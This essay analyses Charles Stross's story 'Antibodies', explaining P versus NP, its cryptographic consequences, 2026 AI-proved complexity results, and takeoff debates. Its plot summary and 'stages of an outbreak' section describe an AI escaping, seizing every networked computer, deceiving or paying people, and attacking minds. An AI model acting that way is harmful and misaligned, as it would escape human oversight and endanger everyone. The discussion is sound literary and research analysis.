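# Charles Stross's "Antibodies": a Proof that P = NP and a Hostile AI Takeoff

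## The story and the ideas it uses

Charles Stross's science fiction short story "Antibodies" appeared in the British magazine *Interzone* in July 2000. A software engineer reads at work that a mathematician has proved P = NP, a statement about which problems computers can solve quickly. The engineer is an agent from a parallel history, sent to keep this one from building artificial intelligence. He takes the proof as a sign that he has failed, that a hostile AI will soon consume the planet, and that he and his colleagues have at most a few days to escape.

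Stross (2006) recalls in a note to the reprint in *Toast* that the story sat unfinished from 1992 until 1998. He wanted to find out whether hard science fiction, the kind that extrapolates strictly from a technical assumption, could be based on the theory of algorithms instead of physics or biology and still have consequences for the whole cosmos. The book's introduction lists the ideas he combined. He took the "singularity", the point at which machines as clever as people start to design cleverer ones and prediction fails, from the writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge. He added the anthropic principle, a family of arguments that link the character of the universe to the existence of observers in it, and the roboticist Hans Moravec's speculations about the many universes of quantum mechanics. He also called the result "brittle", since a technical refutation could arrive at any moment.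 SF Encyclopedia's entry *Stross, Charles* names Vinge's singularity as the largest influence on his career and dates that influence from the story "Lobsters", of June 2001, but "Antibodies" already depends on the idea and is almost a year older.

Gardner Dozois chose the story for *The Year's Best Science Fiction: Eighteenth Annual Collection* (2001). Stross opened his own collection, *Toast: And Other Rusted Futures* (2002, revised 2006), with it, and Dozois and Jack Dann reprinted it in the anthology *A.I.s* (2004). It was also shortlisted for the 2001 Theodore Sturgeon Memorial Award, which went to Ian McDonald's "Tendeléo's Story". Sources disagree about the first printing. The Science Fiction Awards Database's *Theodore Sturgeon Memorial Award 2001* lists *Interzone* 156, June 2000, while the catalogue entry *Antibodies* at Worlds Without End lists number 157, July 2000. Stross's own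 website also lists 157, according to Martha F., a contributor to Stack Exchange's science fiction site. The later printings differ in small details (an alternate-history Edinburgh is the capital of the Viking Empire in *A.I.s* and of the Western Roman Empire in *Toast*), but the plot and the last lines are the same.

### The terms

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is bounded by a polynomial in the size of the input, such as n squared for an input of size n. NP is the class of those for which a computer can check a proposed "yes" answer in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP, because solving a problem is one way to check an answer. The P = NP question is whether the reverse also holds, so that a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check.

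The travelling salesman problem shows the gap between checking an answer and finding one. A salesman has a list of cities and wants the shortest round trip that visits all of them. The yes-or-no version is whether some round trip is shorter than, say, 1,000 kilometres. Checking a proposed route takes a few additions. Finding a short enough route is much harder, because twenty cities allow about 61 quadrillion round trips, whereas twenty squared is only 400. Programmers have far better methods than trying every route, but no known method finishes in polynomial time on every map.

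This yes-or-no version is NP-complete, which means that it is among the hardest problems in NP, and a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem would give one for every problem in NP. A fast method for the traveling salesman problem would therefore prove that P = NP. The email in the story announces such a method, which works at any scale and has a running time that grows as the square of the input size.

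The characters' terminology in Stross's story is less precise than the email's, but their mistakes don't affect the plot. The narrator says that nobody can feasibly settle certain puzzles "in finite time", although trying every route always finishes eventually, even if it takes too long to be practical. Two other characters say "NP-incomplete" when they clearly mean NP-complete.

"Takeoff" is the shift from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. Writers call it hard or sudden when it takes hours to weeks, and gradual when it takes years. Stross's narrator expects a hard takeoff. The economist Robin Hanson uses the term "Great Filter" for whatever makes it rare for dead matter to give rise to a civilisation that spreads visibly through space. Stross does not use that term, but his agents have worked in many histories and have seen AI end enough of them to regard this as the usual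 fate of certain kinds of civilisation.

### The plot

Geoff, the narrator, is repairing a network card in an English office when a colleague reads out the news from a forwarded email. The web page with the proof doesn't load at first, but on Geoff's second try it shows the theorems and some "fun graphics". He feels a tickle at the back of his mind and has to bite his lip to keep from laughing. He prints the page. When he goes back to the site, a notice of withdrawal has replaced the proof.

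He faxes a copy to a number he does not identify and takes the printout to Amin, a software tester with a doctorate in number theory. Amin's first thought is that, if the paper is right, every encryption method has failed except the one-time pad, a cipher whose random key is as long as the message. After a few more minutes he judges the proof "at least credible". He doesn't follow all of it, but he explains that it uses a new theorem about graphs to turn problems like the salesman's into a much simpler form.

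Geoff empties his bank accounts and goes home. By now the paper has vanished from the internet. An academic whom Geoff regards as a mouthpiece of the US National Security Agency (NSA) has posted a warning that the theorem may be faulty, but has not refuted it. Geoff phones the office of the mathematician, John Durant. A woman tells him that Durant is on holiday, suffering from stress, and asks three times who is calling. An anonymous message on a mailing list then reports that the NSA has sealed off Durant's office.

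Geoff alerts Eve, a fellow agent, in a coded telephone call. She calls him Bob, and her cover is a job as an administrator at a university research council. They meet outside a chemist's shop, destroy their old phone cards and board the night train from London to Scotland. In the dining car she tells him that, according to the official account, police shot Durant dead while he was resisting arrest.

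On the train, the agents mostly discuss their failed attempt to hold back computing in this timeline. Eve confirms that Microsoft was one of their operations, and that its crashing operating systems and virus-prone documents were deliberate handicaps. She wishes they had drawn more researchers into commercial work and cut funding for pure mathematics further. Another agent, Mallet, has been using religious campaigners to obstruct biological research. The sabotage goes back to the nineteenth-century computer pioneer Charles Babbage, and Eve regrets that they did not kill Alan Turing a couple of years earlier. Geoff doubts that it would have helped. He thinks it is too late to stop artificial intelligence once a civilisation has the theory of the general-purpose computer and somebody conceives the goal.

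They leave the train at Edinburgh separately, with new clothes and haircuts, to confuse the surveillance cameras. While he waits, Geoff explains to the reader how an AI outbreak runs its course, from the first machine to human brains and beyond, and why he feels safe. He and the other agents have surgical implants, called "silent bicameral partners", that monitor Broca's area, a speech area of the brain, for signs of infection. These implants are the antibodies of the title. If an agent reads something on a screen and suddenly feels that he has heard the funniest joke in the universe, he has just survived an attempt to infect his mind. Geoff adds that Buddhist and Zoroastrian worlds tend to survive high technology, while Jewish, Christian and Muslim ones generally do not.

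The agents plan to reach a loch in the Highlands, where a spacecraft waits underwater to carry them into orbit. From there a ferry will take them to a wormhole near Jupiter that leads home. On the way to Edinburgh's other main station, Geoff notices a traffic camera turning to follow him and Eve. Two policemen stop them and put them in a van. In the interview room two men in suits question them in broken English ("I are uncertain of potential conspiracy extent"), and Geoff realises that an AI is speaking through them. It has grown suspicious because he and Eve understood the importance of Durant's result and had an escape ready. Geoff argues that a young AI first destroys its rivals, then takes all the computing power in its own universe, and finally spreads into the neighbouring ones. He admits that the agents came to make that less likely.

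During the questioning, a bank of screens fills with writhing patterns and the speakers roar. The AI is trying to break into the prisoners' minds through their eyes and ears. Geoff feels more and more like giggling, Eve says something that makes him laugh, and he blacks out. He wakes on the floor to find the screens dark, one of the men apparently dead and the other down. Each agent thinks the other told the joke. They work out that their implants must have acted on their own and killed the local infection. They then drive off in a car, using keys Geoff took from one of the men.

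In the car, Geoff says he thinks they are going to make it. Eve answers "Maybe", and then something strikes her as funny. "Antibodies imply prior exposure to an infection, don't they?" She adds that an immune system has to learn to recognise what it rejects. "So where were we exposed, and why—" She breaks off, shrugs, looks away and says, "Never mind." Geoff replies, "Of course not", and tells the reader that the question was "so obviously silly that there was no point considering it further". They drive in silence to Haymarket Station and join eight or ten other agents waiting for extraction. The story ends with their return to "the only time line that mattered" and to "the warm regard and comfort of a god who really cares".

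### What the summaries get wrong

Short descriptions of "Antibodies" tend to overstate the proof's importance. In its 2006 review of *Toast*, Publishers Weekly left out the AI and wrote that the narrator was running because he had lost the anonymity that encryption gave him. Its 2001 review of *The Year's Best Science Fiction* was more accurate, describing operatives in parallel realities who try to stop artificial intelligences from becoming conscious.

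In Geoff's account, an existing AI uses the theorem that P = NP to grow. He says AI is "alarmingly easy to produce" and compares it to a recipe for making plutonium in the bath. In a typical outbreak, a weak AI makes itself faster and then looks for a loophole in the laws of algorithms "like the one the late Dr. Durant had fingered". Eve adds that biologists computing with DNA could open "yet another route" to a hard takeoff. Martha F. therefore misreads the story when she says the plot depends on P = NP being "a required prerequisite" for intelligent computers. The mistake is understandable, because both agents treat the proof as grounds for immediate evacuation, and Eve connects the superhuman AIs she fears with laboratories that have "probably cracked the same derivative as Durant".

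Other readers take the published proof as the start of everything. *Antibodies* (2025), a blog review, says the theorem breaks cryptography and then the plot turns to an AI run amok. Worlds Without End says only that the announcement heralds the end of humanity, so the proof could be a warning sign or a cause. On the train, Eve suspects a different order. Durant died about an hour after Geoff first raised the alarm, which she thinks is too fast for anyone who had not prepared. She guesses that secret government laboratories found the same result a couple of years earlier and may now be growing two or three AIs of slightly more than human ability. In the police van, she suggests that Durant may have been "a bellwether, intended to flush us out of the woodwork", meaning bait for the agents.

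Her remark in the van is weaker evidence than her remark on the train, because she has just tapped a warning about microphones on Geoff's wrist in Morse code, and some of what she says aloud is a cover story for whoever is listening. A better clue may be in the opening scene, when Geoff looks at the proof on his screen and has to stop himself laughing. Soon afterwards, he attributes a similar sensation to some deep part of him recognising good mathematics. But he later explains that sudden hilarity in front of a screen means that something has just tried to infect the reader. Stross never connects the two passages, but if the later explanation applies to the opening scene, an AI was already at work in the page that announced the proof.

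## What a proof that P = NP would and would not do

The method promised in the email in Stross's story takes about n² steps for n cities. The small exponent matters a great deal, because a proof that P = NP would by itself guarantee only a polynomial number of steps, which could be too many for any computer.

### Thirty cities

Suppose the salesman has to visit 30 cities. Neither the starting point nor the direction of travel matters, so there are 29!/2 possible round trips, or about 4.4 × 10³⁰. A computer that measured a billion of them every second would take about 140 trillion years to finish. That is about 10,000 times the age of the universe, but it is still finite, so Geoff is wrong to rule out a solution in "finite time".

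Michael Held and Richard Karp published a much better method in 1962. For each set of cities and each city in that set, their program stores the length of the shortest partial route that visits the whole set and ends at that city. It works out the entries for large sets from the entries for smaller ones. There are 2ⁿ sets, n possible last cities and n possible cities before the last, so the program takes about n² × 2ⁿ steps.

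| Method | Steps for 30 cities | Time at a billion steps a second | Steps for 60 cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying every route | 4.4 × 10³⁰ | 140 trillion years | 7 × 10⁷⁹ |
| Held–Karp (n² × 2ⁿ) | 10¹² | 16 minutes | 4 × 10²¹ |
| The story's method (n²) | 900 | under a microsecond | 3,600 |

Going from 30 cities to 60 increases Held–Karp's running time from sixteen minutes to about 130,000 years, while the story's method takes four times as long. No method could do much better than the story's, because a table of the distances between 30 cities has 900 entries and a computer needs about 900 steps just to read it.

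Other polynomials are much less useful. At n = 100, a method that takes n²⁰ steps needs 10⁴⁰, whereas a method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs only about 10³⁰. The polynomial method becomes faster at 144 cities, where both need more than 10⁴³ steps, too many to run. The O in the email's "O* (n^2)" also leaves out constant factors, so a method needing 10³⁰ × n² steps would fit the same description.

The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow points out that P could equal NP with an algorithm too slow for anyone to use, or P could differ from NP while existing software is good enough for the cases people care about. He wrote this in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with Bill Gasarch.

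### Encryption

Almost all encryption depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. If P = NP, no such functions exist. Suppose an attacker has the output of such a function and wants the 128-bit input that produced it. The attacker asks whether any input beginning with 0 gives this output. The question is in NP, since running the function checks a proposed input, so a computer can answer it in polynomial time. The attacker writes down 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no, then asks the same question about the second bit. After 128 questions the attacker has the whole input.

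Ordinary secret-key encryption fails in the same way. An attacker who has both a message and its encrypted form asks whether any key beginning with 0 turns one into the other. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the owner's private key can decrypt it. The attacker then asks which private key matches the published one.

The one-time pad would remain secure even if P = NP. The same encrypted text decrypts to "attack at dawn" with one key and "retreat at six" with another, and nothing in the text indicates which message is correct, so faster computing would not help.

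So Amin is right about the one-time pad. He is wrong to imagine commerce servers "succumbing to a brute-force attack", since brute force means trying every key and the new method would make that unnecessary. He also expects the attacks too soon, because someone would first have to convert the cipher into a map of cities, and conversion makes problems bigger. If the map had ten million cities, an n² method would need 10¹⁴ steps, or a little over a day at a billion steps a second. An n⁴ method would need about 300 billion years. Either method would prove that P = NP, but only the n² method would be a practical threat to a bank.

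Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, warned that everything from bank transactions to nuclear secrets is at risk if AI solves P versus NP. That warning applies only to a proof that P = NP. A proof that P ≠ NP, the answer most experts expect, would break no codes. Encryption can also weaken without a new theorem, when engineers run known attacks on faster hardware or write better software for them.

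### From fast search to artificial intelligence

In his 1995 essay *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, Russell Impagliazzo used the name "Algorithmica" for a world where P = NP, or something close to it, is true. People there could not prove their identity with information alone, such as a password, and would need something physical. Computers could also learn from examples to do almost anything that people can do, which is the part relevant to Stross's plot.

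The learning works by finding the smallest circuit that fits the data. The data is a large table of examples, each an input with its correct output, and the question is whether some circuit of at most a million bits reproduces every entry. This question is in NP because checking a proposed circuit is easy. If P = NP, a computer can find such a circuit bit by bit, as the attacker found the key, and then look for a smaller one.

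A small circuit that fits a lot of data will usually predict new cases too. Suppose a circuit that takes a million bits to describe fits 100 million randomly chosen examples. The number of possible circuits of that size has about 301,000 digits. But the chance that a circuit that is wrong on 1% of cases would fit all 100 million examples by luck is 1 in a number with about 436,000 digits. That number is so much larger than the number of circuits that even one such lucky fit is very unlikely. The circuit is therefore almost certain to be right more than 99% of the time on new examples from the same source.

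Fast search would also find proofs. Kurt Gödel saw this in 1956, fifteen years before computer scientists defined NP-completeness. In a letter to John von Neumann, which Scott Aaronson quotes in his survey *P =? NP* (2016), Gödel asked how many steps a machine needs to decide whether a statement has a proof of length n. If the number grew only as n or n², he wrote, machines could take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of seven problems. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow recalls a joke that whoever proved P = NP would collect all seven million by using the result to solve the other six. He adds the condition that the formal proofs must not be too long.

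Writing programs is the use closest to the story's self-improving AI. Suppose someone wants a short program that correctly sorts every list of up to 100 numbers. A fast method for NP questions could find one if it exists, even though the request has two layers, *some* program and *every* list, and so looks harder than an NP question. Whether there is a list on which a given program fails is an NP question, so the method would make each candidate program easy to check. The search for a program that passes would then be an NP question too. The same reasoning works for any fixed number of layers.

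It doesn't work when the number of layers grows with the size of the problem. The first player can force a win at the board game Hex if there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a further winning move, and so on. Larger boards add more layers. Such problems belong to PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Nobody has shown that P = NP would make PSPACE problems easy. Geoff nevertheless tells the AI in the interview room that young gods "go for the P-Space complete problem set", as though Durant's theorem made those problems easy.

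One could defend the line as describing the AI's next ambition. On the train, Eve mentions a device that might achieve it, a "timelike oracle" in an American government laboratory. Stross doesn't explain the phrase, but if it means a computer that sends results into its own past, the device would suit that ambition, because Aaronson and John Watrous proved in 2008 that such a computer could solve exactly the problems in PSPACE. This is an inference from two words in *Antibodies*, which appeared eight years before the proof.

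The AI's terminology is harder to defend. It describes a conversion "from NP-incomplete to P-complete". "P-complete" is a real term for the hardest problems in P, but "NP-incomplete" is not standard. Taken literally, it would mean an NP problem that is not NP-complete, which could be as easy as sorting a list, and a fast method for sorting would not be alarming.

### Where the steps can fail

A mathematician might prove that a fast method exists without finding one. In that case, a method Leonid Levin described in 1973 would already count as fast. His universal search runs every possible program side by side, giving less time to longer programs, and checks whatever they print. It stops when any of them prints a correct answer. If the best program is L bits long, the search takes about 2ᴸ times as long as that program would alone, plus the time for checking.

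L stays the same however many cities there are, so Levin's search runs in polynomial time if any program does. But for a program of only 1,000 bits, about 125 typed characters, the factor is 10³⁰¹. And when no correct answer exists, the search never stops unless somebody knows when to stop it. A proof of P = NP that offered nothing better would win the million dollars, but every cipher could stay in use. Stross avoids this difficulty because people who read Durant's theorem have already turned it into an explicit algorithm, and Amin tells Geoff to rewrite the company's route-finding code.

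Even a practical algorithm would only find answers that a computer can check, such as a short route or a formal proof. Before anyone could use it to design a wiser mind, they would have to replace "wiser" with a test that a program can run, and the search would return whatever passed that test, even if it wasn't wise. In Geoff's account, a young AI uses a loophole like Durant's to reach "higher orders of intelligence", but he doesn't explain how it would recognise one. The AI could score possible successors on a large collection of problems with known answers. By the argument about small circuits, a compact program that passed would probably do well on similar problems, so the theorem would help. It is much less clear how far the gain would extend to unfamiliar kinds of problem.

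A practical P = NP algorithm also could not supply missing data. Fortnow expects such an algorithm to help cure diseases, and part of that work is search, such as finding a molecule to fit a known target. But whether the molecule damages the liver depends on how the liver reacts to it. If nobody has measured that, many different circuits fit the existing data but predict different effects for the new drug, and the smallest one may be wrong, however quickly the algorithm finds it. An AI in this position would have to run experiments, which take as long as the liver takes to respond.

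### Whether AI needs the theorem

Geoff says that AI is easy to produce, and the theorem only helps it to grow. In *Complexity no Bar to AI* (2014), the writer Gwern Branwen suggests that AI might be able to grow without such help. He was answering people who argue that hard problems put a low ceiling on machine intelligence. He replies that they ignore constant factors, extra hardware, and the large rewards that a small advantage in intelligence can bring. Complexity theory mostly describes how hard it is to solve the worst cases exactly, which human brains have never managed either. An approximate solution can be good enough. For example, a delivery company loses very little if its routes are 1% longer than the best possible.

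In Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), Fortnow describes "Optiland", a world with most of the good consequences of P = NP but in which codes remain unbreakable. In 2022 he thought it would be a long time before an AI system could fill in the details of his informal proofs and verify them. By November 2026 AI was finding the proofs itself, and he could cite a computer-generated, formally checked proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, the subject of another Clay problem. The machine Gödel imagined for mathematicians had partly arrived, without the fast algorithm Gödel thought it would need. Fortnow now asks what anybody could do with P = NP, apart from breaking codes, that other methods cannot already do.

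His view of the danger is also almost the opposite of Stross's. Fortnow writes that a practical proof of P = NP would speed up progress "without the angst of LLMs that might rise up against us". (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Gasarch replied under the post that civilisation would first have to get through a period with broken cryptography, and that he had doubts about whether it would. Fortnow's and Stross's views are compatible, because an algorithm that answers NP questions has no aims of its own. In Stross's story, the trouble comes from an AI that already has aims and then gets hold of the algorithm.

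### What AI proved in 2026

Two results in the autumn of 2026 were close enough to P versus NP to be confused with it. On 28 October, Fortnow reported in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI had announced a proof that the exponential-time hypothesis is false. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether n switches can be set to satisfy every rule in a list. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its named position. There are 2ⁿ possible settings. The hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, is that every method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps, for some fixed c greater than zero.

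OpenAI's algorithm beats that for every such c. Apart from a polynomial factor, its running time is 2 raised to a constant times n × log log n / √(log n). Anthropic followed with its own algorithm, which an internal Claude model discovered, according to Anthropic (2026), in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. Both companies supplied proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Readers had the same trouble with OpenAI's proof as Amin has with Durant's. Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, according to 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, and a team rewrote it before publication.

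The improvement is real but useless in practice. With the hidden constant set to 1 and logarithms to base 2, the formula gives no saving at 65,536 switches. At 2⁶⁴ switches, more than any computer could store, it cuts the exponent by only a quarter. The algorithm itself starts to help only on far larger inputs. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's settings that the faster of its two versions just tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. On 4 November Fortnow predicted that no version would ever beat the solvers that engineers already use.

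It doesn't speed up the travelling salesman problem either. That problem can be converted into 3-SAT, but the conversion adds so many variables that the gain disappears, and the best known method still takes roughly 2ⁿ steps. Polynomial-time algorithms for 3-SAT, which P = NP would require, remain a long way off. Gasarch suggested in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) replacing the refuted hypothesis with a weaker one, that for some c between 0 and 1 no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2 to the power nᶜ steps, which would still imply that P differs from NP.

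The other result points towards P ≠ NP. On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in the 1970s about computing with only addition and multiplication. It compares two formulas for a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. If the table has a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables the formulas have more terms but still differ only in their signs. Computers can compute the determinant of a large table quickly, and Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut.

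He was right. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) compares the two proofs. Anthropic's shows that the number of additions and multiplications grows at least as fast as n raised to a power proportional to the cube root of log n. OpenAI's gives a slightly lower bound, with a fourth root instead of a cube root. Because the power keeps rising with n, both bounds outgrow any polynomial, but they are far below the roughly 2ⁿ operations of the best known method.

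Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) why this leaves P versus NP open. An ordinary computer can inspect and rearrange the individual bits of a number, which gives it possible shortcuts that a fixed arrangement of additions and multiplications lacks. Ruling out every shortcut that uses only additions and multiplications doesn't rule out these. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) adds that a proof of the stronger, circuit version of P ≠ NP would have implied VP ≠ VNP, though for some kinds of numbers this requires a further assumption.

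Aaronson had been 97% confident that P ≠ NP, dropped to 95% when the exponential-time hypothesis was disproved, and went back up to 96% after VP ≠ VNP was proved. He thinks a proof of P ≠ NP could follow within days or not for years. Fortnow doesn't expect one in his lifetime "by man or machine", since it would have to rule out every possible fast algorithm, including ones that work in ways nobody would think of. In *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026), he notes that OpenAI's solutions to 372 open problems that October brought the question no closer to an answer, and that its AI had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it tried.

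One of Fortnow's readers objected that Alan Turing had used one short argument to rule out every possible algorithm for the halting problem, the task of predicting whether a program will ever stop. That is a fair reply to the point about infinitely many algorithms, and VP ≠ VNP has since provided another example. But it doesn't supply the method Fortnow says is missing, one that works for ordinary computers with a time limit. Fortnow also admits he has been wrong about how soon AI would find proofs.

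As of 3 December 2026, P versus NP was still open. Most mathematicians believe that P ≠ NP, but they have proved very little in that direction. In June, Fortnow listed some easier problems that people should try first and would probably fail to solve. One was to show that no algorithm solves satisfiability, the general form of 3-SAT, in quadratic time. So nobody could rule out even the n² running time that Stross gave his mathematician.

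## Could one discovery set off a sudden takeoff?

Durant's theorem comes partway through the disaster Geoff fears. While waiting in the food hall at Edinburgh station, he explains how an AI outbreak unfolds, starting with ordinary business.

### The stages of an outbreak

Firms that automate can undersell firms that don't. In Geoff's view, every economy therefore has to automate, except a command economy run to provide jobs. Nobody can go back, because either the workload outgrows manual methods or the only record of how people did the work is inside the software that replaced them. This stage of *Antibodies* assumes that competitors cannot agree to hold back from automating and that no government will make them. This is the least exotic of Geoff's assumptions, but on its own it leads only to dependence on machines. His argument also requires AI to be so easy to produce that somebody in an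 automated economy is bound to produce it.

The first AI is weak and begins by making itself faster. To do this, it must be able to rewrite its own program, and the program must be inefficient enough to leave room for large gains. It then looks for a shortcut like Durant's, which has to make it more intelligent as well as faster, because speed alone would only give it the same answers sooner.

Next it spreads through the networks in search of power and storage, and "days to weeks" after its escape it fills every computer on the planet. For this to happen, most computers must be badly defended. The agents made that more likely by planting security holes in the networking software that Microsoft licensed. The AI must also fit on the machines it captures. A language model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte of memory at one byte per parameter, far more than an ordinary office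 computer has. If thousands of office computers shared the work, each would spend most of its time waiting for data from the others. The theorem could help at this stage too, because Durant's method might find a much smaller program that does the same job.

Finally, the AI learns to infect human brains. Geoff compares the patterns on the interview-room screens to a buffer overflow, an attack in which an overlong input overwrites part of the memory of the program that reads it. The comparison assumes that brains have a similar flaw, that it is much the same in everyone, and that pictures and sounds can exploit it. Flashing lights can cause seizures in some people, but causing a seizure doesn't give an attacker control of the person. This is the weakest stage of the scenario, but a takeoff wouldn't need it, because an AI that controlled every computer could get a lot of help from people by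 paying or deceiving them.

Events move faster than Geoff's timetable. The email arrives on a Friday, and by Saturday an AI is inside Scotland's internet exchange and phone companies and speaking through two men in a police station. But if Eve is right about the secret laboratories, the takeoff is sudden only for people outside them.

Editors and cataloguers have presented "Antibodies" as a story about takeoff. In their headnote in *A.I.s*, Dozois and Dann warn that when people begin to worry about creating a superintelligent AI, "it may already be too late to do anything about it". That warning doesn't depend on the takeoff being fast. On the train, Geoff traces the disaster to early twentieth-century mathematical logic, so by his reckoning it had been too late for decades. Speed does matter in the synopsis at Worlds Without End, which says that Geoff might not escape, "with this being such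 a hard take-off". The agents' rush to leave also depends on speed.

### One big insight or thousands of small ones

In late 2008, Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, or "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the improvements to itself until it can take over most industries. The closest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart's team. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers were unusually good for building better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and videoconferencing. But its tools did not make it radically more productive, even at improving tools, and by the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding.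 Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped the team much. He argued that besides a few key insights, most tools need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought the appearance of animal brains, and then of human brains, made better precedents. He put most weight on what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement. Engelbart's mouse saved him time but didn't improve his brain, whereas an AI that rewrites its own program improves the thing doing the rewriting. Yudkowsky also suggested that one AI might take over the internet's poorly defended computers and then defend them against other AIs, which is almost exactly what Geoff expects.

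Later in the debate Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear pile, where the outcome depends on whether each fission causes more or less than one further fission. Suppose each improvement to an AI makes 0.9 further improvements possible. Then the total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10, and progress stops there. If each improvement makes 1.1 more possible, progress never stops, but its speed depends on how long each round of improvements takes. At 1.1, the number of improvements per round doubles about every seven rounds, which takes seven hours if a round lasts an hour and almost two years if every round needs a three-month training run. A sudden takeoff requires short rounds, so making itself faster is a sensible first step for Geoff's AI.

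Hanson also listed conditions that give one competitor a large lead. A lead tends to be larger when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and smaller when information leaks. Durant's theorem is an extreme case of both, since everything depends on a single idea and Durant posts it on a public web page. By Hanson's reasoning, a published theorem might change the world quickly without giving anyone control of it. The story has a single winner because someone removes the page and the secret laboratories may have had a head start.

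Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how brain-like AI might work, restated the case for a sudden takeoff in "Foom & Doom" (2025). He expects language models to fall short of superintelligence, and a small group to find a different, fairly simple method that is closer to how the human cortex learns. He guesses that once this method does anything impressive, superintelligence might be only 0 to 30 person-years of research away. The method would need little computing power, so the group would not have to be rich. He cites the brain as evidence that such a method exists. Of these arguments, his is the closest to Stross's story, whose Durant is "a lone oddball researcher". Because Byrnes expects the decisive advance to come from somewhere else, progress in language models, however rapid, neither refutes nor supports his argument.

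Paul Christiano made the classic case for a gradual takeoff in "Takeoff speeds" (2018). He defined a gradual takeoff as one in which economic output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. His main argument was that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that will already have changed the world. He also argued that human brains are a poor precedent for a sudden jump in AI. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to invent technology, so a small change could greatly increase that ability, whereas AI developers constantly select for useful abilities and will have taken the easy gains earlier. A gradual takeoff could still be harmful and fast by ordinary standards, and Christiano pointed out that his view implied AI would have larger effects sooner.

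### What the measurements show

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks" (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency was improving about sixfold a year, so a developer could match last year's result with a sixth of the computation. At that rate, the gain in two weeks is about 7%, and a thousandfold gain takes nearly four years. To get the thousandfold gain in two weeks, an AI would have to make research go about a hundred times faster.

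However, the annual figure does not show whether the gains came gradually or all at once. Twelve monthly gains of 16% multiply to about six, and so does a single sixfold jump on one day with no gains for the rest of the year. Only the single jump would look like Durant's theorem. A breakdown of the total is needed to tell the two apart.

For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models, removed recent improvements (up to 2023) one at a time, and measured how much more computation each model then needed to reach the same score. Most of the improvements saved less than half of the computation. Their effects also overlapped, so all of them together gave only a 7.9-fold saving, compared with the 21.7-fold saving predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

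Two advances accounted for most of the rest. The larger was the change from LSTMs, networks that read a text one piece at a time, to transformers, which process a whole passage in parallel. The other was a better rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of text it learns from. In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, the first contributed a factor of 352 and the second a factor of 3.7, out of a total of 3,360. Everything else contributed a factor of about 2.6, so on this evidence Hanson's thousands of small insights contributed much less than the two large advances.

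Yet the big discoveries did not take full effect suddenly. On small models, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about 8-fold at one level of performance and 29-fold at a better one. It was about 77-fold at the amounts of computation that developers used in 2017, the year Google researchers introduced the transformer, and it grew as they used more. The leading models' computation rose about fourfold a year, or nearly 5,000-fold over the six years to 2023. So much of the benefit of the largest algorithmic discovery in the record came only after years of building and buying computers. The experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 are extrapolations, but the advantage was already growing within the range tested.

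*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares two simple models of how an AI's capability depends on the quality of its algorithms, A, and the amount of training computation, T. Economists usually multiply the two. With A = 10 and T = 20, capability is 200, and making the algorithms a hundred times better raises it to 20,000. At the opposite extreme, capability equals whichever of A and T is smaller. It then starts at 10, and the same improvement in algorithms raises it only to 20, where it stays until somebody adds computers. The paper also gives a reason to doubt that computation would limit progress this much. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were working with ever larger computers. An AI trying to improve itself on a fixed number of machines might look for algorithms that work well on few, as university laboratories do.

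Tom Davidson, who studies whether AI could improve its own software without extra hardware, thinks this obstacle is small. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), he argues that its size depends on how a company measures its progress. If the company compares algorithms over ten years, it also counts gains that came from larger computers. Over a few months its computers barely change, so the progress it measures would mostly continue without new ones. Davidson guesses that companies measure over the shorter period, and asks them to publish the data. If he is right, a takeoff over months or a few years remains possible. His argument concerns a stream of algorithmic improvements, none of which has to be decisive.

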